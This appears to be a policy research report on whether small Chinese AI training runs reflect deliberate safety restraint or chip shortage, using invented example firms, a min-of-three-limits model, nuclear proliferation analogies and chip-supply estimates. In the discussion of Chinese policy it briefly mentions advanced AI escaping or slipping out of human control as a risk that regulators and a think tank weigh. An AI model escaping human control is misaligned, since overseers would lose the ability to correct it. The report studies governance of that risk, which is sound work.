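# Telling deliberate caution from chip shortage in Chinese frontier AI

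## What would count as safety-motivated restraint in Chinese AI?

Developers create large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals, in a training run. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the model predicts its training text well. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. This equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the duration. Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for ninety days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

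Size matters because models trained with more computing power ("compute") have tended to be more capable. The abilities that worry safety researchers, such as helping with cyberattacks or making pathogens, have tended to grow along with general ones. Training compute is also one of the few facts about a model that outsiders can estimate when the developer discloses little.

By this measure Chinese developers have trailed. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, compared the largest Chinese language models with the largest from elsewhere, using data up to January 2025. From late 2021, training compute grew about 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold for the others. At that pace, the Chinese models would have needed roughly two more years to match the level the others had already reached. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI inferred the compute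 of eleven important models from their test scores and may have missed some Chinese models.

The gap in capability is smaller. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day overtook Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A developer might train with less compute because of a chip shortage, thrifty engineering, business priorities, or concern about what a stronger model might do, and only the last of these is a safety motive.

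### The developers and the export controls

Nine companies matter most. Four are internet giants: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and runs China's leading cloud business; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tencent, which owns WeChat; and the search company Baidu. The other five are startups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that still funds it. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, and its backers include technology companies and state entities.

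*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as working under tighter limits on compute and money, so that each concentrates on a single flagship model, while Alibaba can use its own data centres to maintain a family of models. Many of these models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the parameters for each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, so a total parameter count is a poor guide to the size of the training run.

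Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted Chinese AI companies' access to the most powerful chips and Chinese factories' access to the equipment they would need to make their own. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts these controls and the decision by the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the equipment too. The chip rules are based on performance thresholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Nvidia's H200 has nine times the processing power the thresholds permit, but President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China. Rules of November 2026 extend the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad. The Chinese government has also contributed to the scarcity by encouraging companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary, as CSIS's *China's Localization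 Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports. For a developer, either government's policy is an imposed constraint, meaning a limit that it did not choose.

### Four conditions

Safety-motivated restraint means that a developer could have done more, knew that it could, and chose not to because of the harm that a more capable or more widely available model might do.

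Redleaf, an invented company in Shanghai, owns ten thousand chips like those in the calculation above and could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. Its engineers tell the board this, and its safety team reports that a model of that size could probably guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The board shows safety-motivated restraint when it ends the run after fifteen days, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because of the safety team's report.

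Changing any one of several facts would mean that the small run was no longer safety-motivated restraint, though Redleaf would publish the same model, of the same size, in every version. If Redleaf had 1,700 chips instead of ten thousand, ninety days of work would yield the same 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The safety team would still write its report and the board would still agree with it, but neither would make any difference, because the company would lack the chips for a larger run. If Redleaf had all ten thousand chips but its engineers wrongly believed that the machines would break down after fifteen days, the small run would be a mistake, because the board cannot turn down an option it does not know it has. If the board knew everything, overruled the safety team and ordered the full run, but a power failure ended it on the fifteenth day, the small run would be an accident, even if the company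 later said otherwise. If the board stopped on day fifteen because the model already matched the competition and renting the chips to customers would earn more, that would be an efficiency choice.

The first condition is hard to apply to real cases, because what a company could do depends on its money as well as its chips. Chan attributes the startups' lack of compute to both the export controls and limited capital. The gap in capital is wide even among the largest companies. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A company that needs its chips to serve paying customers could still train a bigger model by turning some customers away, so it meets the first condition. If it declines to do so for the sake of revenue, it fails the fourth.

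A second complication is the state. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes it as certain that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing their models, through the law or otherwise. If it did so out of fear of misuse, the restraint would be the government's, and the company would be acting under constraint. "Chinese restraint" can refer to a company or to the state, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

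A developer can have several motives at once, so the practical test for the fourth condition is whether it would have gone ahead had it believed the stronger model to be harmless. If it would have stayed small anyway, its worries may be sincere, but they were not the deciding reason. Developers also have many reasons to stay small that are unrelated to safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risk, describes the Chinese AI community as less occupied with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) than with useful applications. A company with those priorities may train less without having thought about danger.

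A developer's position in the race also affects the test. Chinese experts have told Webster that if advanced models produce unexpected dangers, the Americans will probably meet them first. A developer some months behind can watch what happens to the leaders and reasonably conclude that the next step is safe. It then has less reason to hold back, so going ahead is not in itself a sign of recklessness.

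### Where a developer can hold back

The Redleaf board held back on the scale of training, one of four points at which a developer can hold back. Restraint at this point requires the greatest sacrifice, and a chip shortage can most easily produce the same result here.

A developer can train a model at full scale and leave out particular dangerous skills. In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator released the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It recommends excluding sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Filtering data takes very little compute, so a chip shortage cannot explain it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weaker measure, since the knowledge stays in the model.

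Chinese developers have mostly released models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can easily remove such a model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release between open and closed, with weights published only when there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks.

Lastly, a developer can keep a model on its own servers and limit its features or users. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. It first admitted only organisations it trusted, and then built a less capable version for the public. Under a DeepSeek policy of December 2026, approval to offer a model through the company's website does not include approval to publish the model's weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*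 (2026).

Chip shortage could explain restricting access to a model better than it could explain withholding the weights. When a company publishes its weights, other people's computers do much of the work of running the model. Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve users while they train the next model, which gives a company short of chips a reason to publish. Withholding weights therefore fits badly with shortage as an explanation. It fits better with a wish to charge for access, and Webster thinks business is the most likely reason Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own service. Restricting who may use a model on the company's servers is more ambiguous, because a waiting list may be a precaution or a way to ration chips.

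### The meanings of *anquan*

The fourth condition depends on the developer's reason, and the wording of that reason can be ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection against accidents and harm in general) and security (protection against attack). Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) translates the phrase for the field as "AI safety/security" where the context doesn't show which sense is meant. A Chinese company that cites *anquan* as its reason for holding something back may mean any of at least three things.

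The first meaning of *anquan* (safety) is control of content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which has led on AI regulation, sits under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judge that a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, mainly concerns output to which the Party objects, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. Companies use the word in the same way. Jackson's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (2025) reports that when Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe in 2025, "safe" covered incitement to crime, toxic speech and politically sensitive content. Its developers published the model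 with open weights. A model can be *anquan* in this sense and still carry every risk that would worry a biosecurity expert.

*Anquan* can also mean the security of systems and of the nation. An earlier Chinese standard on generative AI, which CSET also translated, calls for a security assessment of the supply chain along with checks for bias, privacy and copyright. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tests coding models, AI agents, smartphones and infrastructure, all under the label *anquan*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute's July 2025 results for coding models covered fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and placed two in the high-risk class. Because the tests were of coding models, that rating doesn't show whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

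The third meaning is catastrophic risk, the usual sense of "AI safety" among English-speaking specialists. Official documents increasingly address it. Framework 2.0 covers terrorists' access to weapons knowledge and the loss of human control over AI. Sheehan and Singer think its drafters wrote mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a diplomatic text would be. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risk in September 2026. But Sheehan and Singer find that political content has been the main driver of China's binding rules and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. According to a summary in *AI Safety in China*, one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked the problem medium to low because it thought this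 unlikely in the near term.

For the fourth condition, the harm must be damage the model itself might do, through misuse or by escaping control. Withholding a model because hackers could use it to attack power grids qualifies, but obeying a censorship rule or keeping a valuable technology from foreign competitors does not. A Chinese official could describe all three as *anquan*, so a statement that names specific harms is much stronger evidence than one that uses the word alone. DeepSeek's December policy names cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

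### Two errors and what they cost

An observer can mistake shortage for caution, or caution for shortage. Someone who makes the first error expects training runs to stay small after more chips arrive. A government with that expectation might loosen its export controls, or sign an agreement without asking for any means of checking it, and then watch the runs grow as fast as the new supply allows, because only the shortage had kept them small.

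The other error is to mistake caution for a chip shortage. If some Chinese developers or officials already hold back because they fear the same disasters as their American counterparts, the two sides have a basis for an agreement, but a government that attributes all restraint to a lack of chips will not look for it. This matters in practice because the United States and China launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026.

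Doubt about Chinese caution also affects policy. In December 2025 DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with a system card, the document that describes a model and its testing, but mentioned no pre-release safety tests in it. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, wrote that the omission strengthened the case for American companies to race and for chip controls. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run the tests without publishing the results. If it had, readers who took the omission for indifference to safety would have hardened their policy views against a developer that was more careful than it appeared.

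## Why does the size of a training run not show why it is small?

An outsider who knew only the size of Redleaf's run could not have told whether the invented company kept it small because it feared a virus, had too few chips, lost its power supply or preferred to rent out its machines. The same is true of real developers, and a short formula shows why.

### Three limits and one number

A developer's chips allow a run of a certain size, C. This counts every chip that the developer could put to the task, including those that now serve customers. The developer will also pay for a run only up to some size, E, beyond which the extra capability would bring in less than it cost. Finally, there is the largest run that the developer thinks safe, S. For a developer that never worries about danger, S is unlimited. If a developer trains the largest model that all three limits permit, the observed run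 R is the smallest of them:

R = min(C, E, S)

The smallest limit is the binding constraint. Raising either of the others leaves R where it was.

An outsider sees R, usually as an estimate, and none of the three limits. Since R cannot exceed any of them, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP shows that S is at least 3 × 10^25, so the developer cannot have thought runs of that size too dangerous to carry out. But if chips or cost fixed the size, the run gives no upper bound on S, and statisticians would call it a censored observation of S. Similarly, a sold-out hall with 500 seats shows that at least 500 people wanted to come, but not whether 501 or 50,000 did.

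Lantern and Harbour are two invented developers. Both have enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and both would be willing to pay for a run of up to 2 × 10^26. Lantern's board has privately decided to stop at 10^26 because of the danger, while Harbour's board would never stop for that reason. Today both train with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what happens as their chip supply grows.

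| Chips allow (C) | Lantern trains (S = 10^26) | Harbour trains (S unlimited) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

The two companies behave identically until their chip supply has more than tripled. If runs larger than 8 × 10^25 were not worth paying for, the companies would behave identically however many chips they had, because both would stop at that size for business reasons.

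Knowing C as well as R helps only partly. If the developer had enough chips for a run of 10^26 and used 3 × 10^25, shortage did not set the size, so either cost or caution did. If it used all its capacity, shortage did set the size, and S could be any value at or above R. In practice, outsiders estimate C as a range. If that range is 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, a run of 3 × 10^25 could have used all of the developer's capacity or half of it.

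C also depends on how long a developer is willing to wait. Redleaf's chips would perform twice as many operations in 180 days as in 90. Most developers could train a larger model if they waited longer, but it would be out of date by the time it was finished. Deciding how long is too long to wait is partly a business judgement.

### What each claim about concern needs as proof

Arguments about Chinese caution often confuse three claims. The weakest is that influential people at the developer believe stronger models could do serious harm. A stronger claim is that this concern would make the developer stop at some larger scale if it had the chips and money to get there. The strongest is that the latest run would have been larger without the concern. At Lantern, influential people have this concern and it would stop the developer at 10^26, but it did not make the latest run smaller.

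Fairly modest evidence can show that a lab is concerned, such as a statement that names particular harms or a team that tests models for them. This evidence doesn't show whether the concern would ever stop the lab from doing anything. Harbour could employ researchers who sign public warnings about human extinction and still have an unlimited S, if its board would overrule them.

The claim that concern would limit a developer's training runs at a larger scale is harder to prove because that situation has not arisen. The best available evidence would be a rule the developer set in advance, with a stated threshold and someone with the power to enforce it, and a record of keeping such rules when they cost money. Even then the claim remains a prediction, since a board can rewrite its rules as the threshold approaches.

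To prove that concern about harm currently limits the size of a run, one has to show that C and E were both larger than R, meaning that the developer had the chips and the business case for a bigger run. One also needs evidence that the developer kept the run small because of the harm, such as a record of the meeting or testimony from people who attended. Spare chips alone show only that a shortage was not the reason.

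Disproving the strongest claim does not disprove the others. A government deciding whether to loosen export controls needs to know whether concern would limit training runs at a larger scale, because looser controls raise C. Showing that Chinese developers currently use every chip they have does little to answer that question.

A developer that trails the American leaders may sincerely limit the size of its training runs, but treat as safe any size the leaders have already trained without disaster. Its limit is then at least as large as the biggest American run, so as long as it has less compute than the leaders, it will run out of chips before it reaches the limit. The limit would restrict its runs only if it caught up, and until then nobody could learn from those runs that the limit existed.

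### Limits that move together

The formula treats the three limits as separate and fixed, but several things can tie them together.

Chip supply and caution can limit a training run to the same size. If the chip limit C and the safety limit S both equal 3 × 10^25, ten thousand more chips would not enlarge the run, because the developer would still think a larger one unsafe. Discovering that larger models are harmless would not enlarge it either, because the developer would still lack the chips. An investigator who removed one limit at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and would have to remove both to see that each was enough to restrict the run. Nearly equal limits can also mislead. If C is 3 × 10^25 and S is 3.3 × 10^25, doubling the chips enlarges the run by only a tenth, and an observer may conclude that the developer was never short of chips.

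Companies have reasons to produce an exact tie between their chip limit and their safety limit, S. A developer that never means to train beyond 3 × 10^25 will not buy chips for 10^26, so its caution looks like a shortage. Conversely, a developer that cannot get beyond 3 × 10^25 has little reason to pay its safety team to study what a model three times larger might do. It may have no S at all, because nobody there has decided where to stop.

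A chip shortage also changes the efficient size of a run. Suppose that each doubling of a run brings in about $70 million more revenue, and that 10^24 FLOP costs $2 million. Revenue in millions of dollars then grows as 100 × ln R, where R is the size of the run in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the next unit brings in about $100/R million. The company gains by enlarging the run until that amount falls to $2 million, at fifty units, so the efficient size E is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a shortage doubles the price of computing, the company stops at twenty-five units, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it owns enough chips for 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it will leave some out of the run and rent them to others at the high price. An auditor would find spare capacity and a decision based on profit, and would record an efficiency choice. That record would be accurate but incomplete, because without the shortage the run would have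 been twice as large.

A chip shortage also pushes engineers towards methods that need less compute. These methods lower the safety limit as measured in FLOP, because danger depends on what a model can do. If better methods let 5 × 10^25 FLOP achieve what used to take 10^26, Lantern's limit halves even though its board is no more worried than before.

Chip supply depends partly on choices made by the government rather than by developers. Beijing steers companies away from American chips to build up a domestic chip industry. From abroad, turning down chips may look like restraint, but the decision need not reflect concern about what AI models might do.

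Finally, R usually refers to the final run, which is only part of the computation a developer does. Developers run experiments beforehand, many of which fail. Afterwards they do post-training, which uses further examples and trial and error to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. A developer with 10^26 FLOP for a project might use a third of it on the final run, while a rival with 3 × 10^25 in total uses nearly all of it, so R could be about the same for both. A cautious developer could also hold back only in post-training, for example by declining to train a model further on finding software vulnerabilities, which would not make the final run any smaller.

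Even the size of the final training run may be an inference. If a developer deliberately left tested skills out of its model, Epoch AI's estimates from test scores would be too low, and the developer's caution would look like a smaller run.

### States without the bomb

Political scientists were working on a similar problem long before large AI models existed. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some could not build them and others do not want them, but the two groups look alike from the outside.

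Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. They say it is willing only if it faces a grave security threat and has no ally that reliably protects it against that threat. A state without nuclear weapons therefore lacks willingness, opportunity or both. Similarly, a small training run shows only that deliberate caution, a chip shortage or both limited its size.

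The informative cases are states that had the opportunity to build a bomb. Researchers call a state "latent" if it can produce the material for one, by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have ever had this ability. Ten of them acquired nuclear weapons. Another seventeen had a weapons programme at some point but did not end up with weapons, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a programme. So more than two thirds of the states that could make bomb material did not acquire nuclear weapons. For the remaining 160 or so countries, the lack of a bomb is almost no evidence of what their governments would have done with the means to build one.

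Other counts are close to this one. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found 31 latent countries between 1939 and 2012. Lodgaard, describing a later book by Fuhrmann on the same period, lists thirteen states that could make only laboratory quantities of the material, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten that went on to build nuclear weapons.

A 1977 forecast illustrates the gap between ability and action. A team under Albert Wohlstetter named nine states without nuclear weapons that had full access to bomb material and, it estimated, could build a weapon within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa built one. Pakistan, which the team had placed in a slower group about four years from a bomb, tested one in 1998.

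Knowing that a government or company could have built something does not tell us why it didn't. According to Whitlark and Mehta, West Germany treated its latent nuclear capacity as leverage and bargained hard with Washington over what it would get for not building a bomb. In Egypt in the 1960s, President Nasser gave his nuclear programme a low priority and a small budget, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) quotes a former officer who said the leadership did not want a successful bomb to create heroes. Neither government held back because it thought the weapon too dangerous to exist. An AI developer with spare chips and a small model could likewise have reasons that no outsider has thought to look for.

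### Measuring opportunity and willingness

Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, built the first statistical model of why particular countries became nuclear powers when they did. He found that a state that becomes able to build the bomb will not necessarily do so eventually, because political and military factors accounted for the decisions.

Two later studies introduced measures that became standard in the field, as Gartzke and Kroenig describe. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that separates three stages on the way to a weapon. Modellers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, tested their own predictions against the data and list its categories as not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not yet taken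 it, and multinomial logit, which estimates the chances of several possible outcomes at once. States were more likely to proliferate when they were more economically developed, faced greater external threats, lacked a great power's security guarantee, or had weaker ties to the world economy. Economic development mostly affects a state's opportunity to proliferate, while the other three factors mostly affect its willingness.

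The stages are the most useful part of this design for anyone interested in AI. A state that explores nuclear weapons and goes no further has shown some willingness, which a plain list of nuclear and non-nuclear states would not show.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) put more work into measuring opportunity. According to Sagan, they scored each state on seven indicators:

- uranium deposits or uranium already produced
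- metalworking skill, judged by steel or aluminium output
- chemical engineers, judged by acid production
- capacity to make nitric acid
- electricity supply
- nuclear expertise, judged by three years of running a research reactor
- electronics and explosives specialists, judged by whether the country made or assembled motor vehicles and made radios or televisions

They found that states with more of this latent capability were much more likely to start a weapons programme. They also concluded that the spread of technology had outweighed the restraining effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

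Sagan shows that the indicators could be badly wrong. By this scoring, Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium from reactor fuel and would test a weapon in 2006. South Africa also scored short of full capability, although it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The indicators covered industry in general but left out enriched uranium and plutonium, one of which every bomb needs. The measure of spreading technology was weaker still, since Jo and Gartzke used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938.

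The link between nuclear capability and weapons programmes is also hard to interpret, because states may build up the capability to have the option of a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta find that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity drive states to acquire enrichment and reprocessing, while energy needs generally do not. A state's opportunity to build a bomb may therefore depend partly on its willingness. Likewise, a company's chip supply may depend partly on how much it wants to train large models.

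### What the critics found

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, identify five problems in this body of work. The dates on which nuclear programmes began and ended are ambiguous, and researchers seldom check whether their findings hold for other plausible dates. The studies leave out factors such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and use poor stand-ins for others. Researchers often choose data and methods for convenience rather than to suit the question. Some findings repeat what people already knew or believed, and some neglect information that matters for policy. Montgomery and Sagan illustrate the danger of relying on ready-made data sets with the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, both of which had tested nuclear weapons the year before. They also warn against applying the statistical results hastily to policy.

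Better data would not solve the deepest problem in measuring the NPT's effect, which is that states join for different reasons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes states that never wanted the bomb and joined gladly from states that wanted it, joined under pressure and then could not proceed. In other states, later leaders regret that their predecessors joined. All of these states appear in the data as members without weapons, and all have an incentive to claim they never wanted the bomb. Econometricians call such questions "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that because of how the data arise, no number of observations can isolate the effect. Of thirteen earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had mixed or statistically insignificant results.

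In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem by estimating how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in each year, then comparing members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14 per cent. CSIS regards this as the most credible statistical answer so far. It is not proof, because it assumes the researchers could measure how much each state wanted the bomb, which states hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

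### Which lessons apply to a few AI developers

Sagan's criticism of the capability indicators also applies to AI. A measure of what a Chinese developer could train should start from the advanced chips it can actually use, including those it rents. Counting its engineers or patents, or measuring the size of the Chinese economy, would be like counting television factories. Sagan also distinguishes what a state could eventually build without help from how quickly it could build a weapon from its current position. A developer might be unable to train at 10^26 FLOP this spring but able to by next winter, so a claim about inability needs a date.

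Intermediate steps are useful evidence for AI too. Failed attempts are especially informative, because a state that tries to enrich uranium and fails has shown that it was willing. Sagan reproduces a 2005 count in which eighteen countries had shown interest in enriching uranium with centrifuges and seven had succeeded. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be abandoned training runs and unsuccessful attempts to buy chips. A list of finished models omits both. It also omits any developer that considered a large run and decided against it, so the most cautious companies may be missing from the data.

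The statistical methods used to study the treaty do not work for Chinese AI developers because there are too few cases. With nine main developers and about four years since the export controls began, there are at most thirty-six company-years to study, whereas 150 countries over forty years would yield six thousand country-years. If the true difference between two groups of developers were as large as the one Fuhrmann and Lupu report between members and non-members of the treaty, eighteen company-years in each group would be expected to yield about one event in the first and probably none in the second, too few to distinguish from chance. Reclassifying a single company would shift any percentage of the nine by eleven points. The nine are also not independent cases, since they share a government, a chip market and one another's published methods.

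The AI case is easier than the NPT case in one respect, because Chinese developers did not choose to fall under American export controls. States choose whether to join the NPT, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members fairly. The advantage is limited, because the controls reached all Chinese developers and left no otherwise similar Chinese companies for comparison. American companies were not subject to the controls, but they also differ from the Chinese ones in money, customers and government.

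Training runs are more revealing than bombs because they vary in size and happen repeatedly. A state either has a bomb or doesn't, and may take a decade or more to get one. In a 2005 count, centrifuge programmes took an average of fourteen years to reach significant production. A developer may train several large models in two years, and each one either raises the lower bound on what it considered safe at the time or leaves it unchanged. But nuclear tests are hard to hide, whereas a developer can decline to publish how much compute it used.

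Concealment may also work differently for AI developers than for states seeking nuclear weapons. A state that wants the bomb has reason to seem uninterested. A developer short of chips may prefer to call its small model prudent, while one that obtained chips in breach of the controls has reason to understate how many it has. A company's own explanation therefore needs checking whether it cites caution or a chip shortage. There may also be no settled intention to discover. Sagan describes some governments as ambivalent, with leaders who are undecided or deeply divided about how far to go, and a company that has never had the chips for a dangerous model may be in the same position.

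CSIS suggests detailed case histories as an alternative to statistics, and with nine developers little else is possible. Some historical evidence suggests that outsiders can learn to judge intentions this way. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80 per cent of those that later events could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s as the intelligence services learned from their early failures. Those analysts had secret government sources that most people who study Chinese AI companies lack. But new models appear much more often than new nuclear programmes, so an analyst who records a forecast of what a developer will do with its next delivery of chips may find out within a year whether the forecast was right.

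## How far does computing power limit Chinese developers?

A chip shortage explains a small training run only if the run was limited by C, the largest run that the developer's chips allow. The evidence about C consists of outside estimates of training runs, chip counts, measurements of chip performance, job advertisements and remarks by leaders of Chinese laboratories. Nearly all of it points to real scarcity, but it is less clear whether that scarcity sets the size of the final run, because developers also need chips for experiments and for customers.

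### The gap in training compute

Epoch AI used a database of 2,361 AI models to estimate that training compute grew 2.9-fold a year for the largest Chinese language models and 4.8-fold for the largest non-Chinese ones. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. In each group it kept the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, then dropped those that did not work with language, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It plotted them on a logarithmic scale, where constant growth appears as a straight line, and fitted a line to each group, allowing one bend where that improved the fit.

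The largest Chinese models were about two years behind, which at their growth rate of 2.9-fold a year implies a gap of about eightfold (2.9 × 2.9 = 8.4). Epoch AI also tried a statistically close alternative in which the Chinese models grew 3.5-fold a year and the others 4.3-fold. That reduces the lag to a year and a half and the gap to about 6.5-fold. If the trends had continued, the gap in May 2026 would have been between ninefold and seventeenfold, depending on the fit, but this estimate extrapolates from old data and is no substitute for a new count.

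The preferred fit puts the bend in the Chinese trend line at October 2021, a year before the first export controls. If that date is right, the controls cannot have started the divergence, though they may have prolonged it. The date is uncertain because Epoch AI required each segment to span at least ten models, and the alternative fit puts the break in April 2021. But both dates precede the controls, which is evidence against attributing the whole gap to them. Money, business priorities and a later start could all have contributed.

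### How many chips there are, and who has them

Most of the AI chips in China have been American. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million chips to China in 2024. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year. This five-to-one ratio probably overstates Nvidia's lead in computing power, because most of the million were models that it had slowed down to stay under the export thresholds. Smugglers probably also brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips.

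Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for most of its chips. US controls prevent SMIC from getting the best chipmaking machines, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC also made over two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which went to companies acting as fronts for Huawei. TSMC has since stopped shipping to the customer involved.

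Other Chinese suppliers add to the total. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), by Ryan Cunningham of the newsletter Machine Yearning, estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 chips in 2025, that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year, and that more than 10,000 Biren chips are in use. Developers cannot simply pool these chips, because each make uses different software, number formats and connections. There is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makes.

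China's total computing power is large compared with what any single training run needs. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP in a year. At 30 per cent of rated speed, which Huawei has reported for one of its own training runs, they would perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough for a hundred runs of the size Redleaf's ten thousand chips could complete in ninety days. But dozens of companies share the chips, and much of the computing goes to answering users, so the country could have enough chips for many large runs without any one developer having enough for even one.

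China's computing power is also spread thinly among its companies. Meituan, best known for food delivery, disclosed in 2026 that it had trained a model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham infers from Meituan's remarks about memory that these were of the Ascend 910B class, each rated at 376 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek's founder has reportedly said his company has about 20,000 Nvidia H-class chips or their equivalent, and an H100 is rated at 989 trillion. On paper, each company's chips therefore total roughly 2 × 10^19 operations a second, though DeepSeek's are better in practice because Nvidia chips deliver more of their rated speed.

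### What a Huawei chip can do

Judged by their specifications, individual Chinese chips are moderately behind Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 750 trillion operations a second and Nvidia's B200 at 2,250 trillion, a threefold gap in raw speed, down from about tenfold in 2018. The B200 also moves data between its memory and its processor two and a half times as fast. In DeepSeek's own tests, a 910C reached about 60 per cent of the performance of an H100, an Nvidia chip two years older than the B200.

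Inference and training depend on these strengths to different degrees. During inference, when a company runs a finished model for users, the chips spend much of their time fetching the model and the conversation from memory. Training needs far more arithmetic, and every chip in the cluster must exchange results with the others at each step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands. Cunningham compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 on this basis. The right-hand column below applies his ratios to the 16,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei has reportedly allocated to DeepSeek.

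| Task | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 | 16,000 Ascends are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | about 2 | about 8,000 GB300s |
| Running models for users | 3 to 5 | about 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 | about 1,600 to 2,000 |

DeepSeek's founder used a ratio of four to one, which Cunningham thinks reasonable for inference and far too generous for training.

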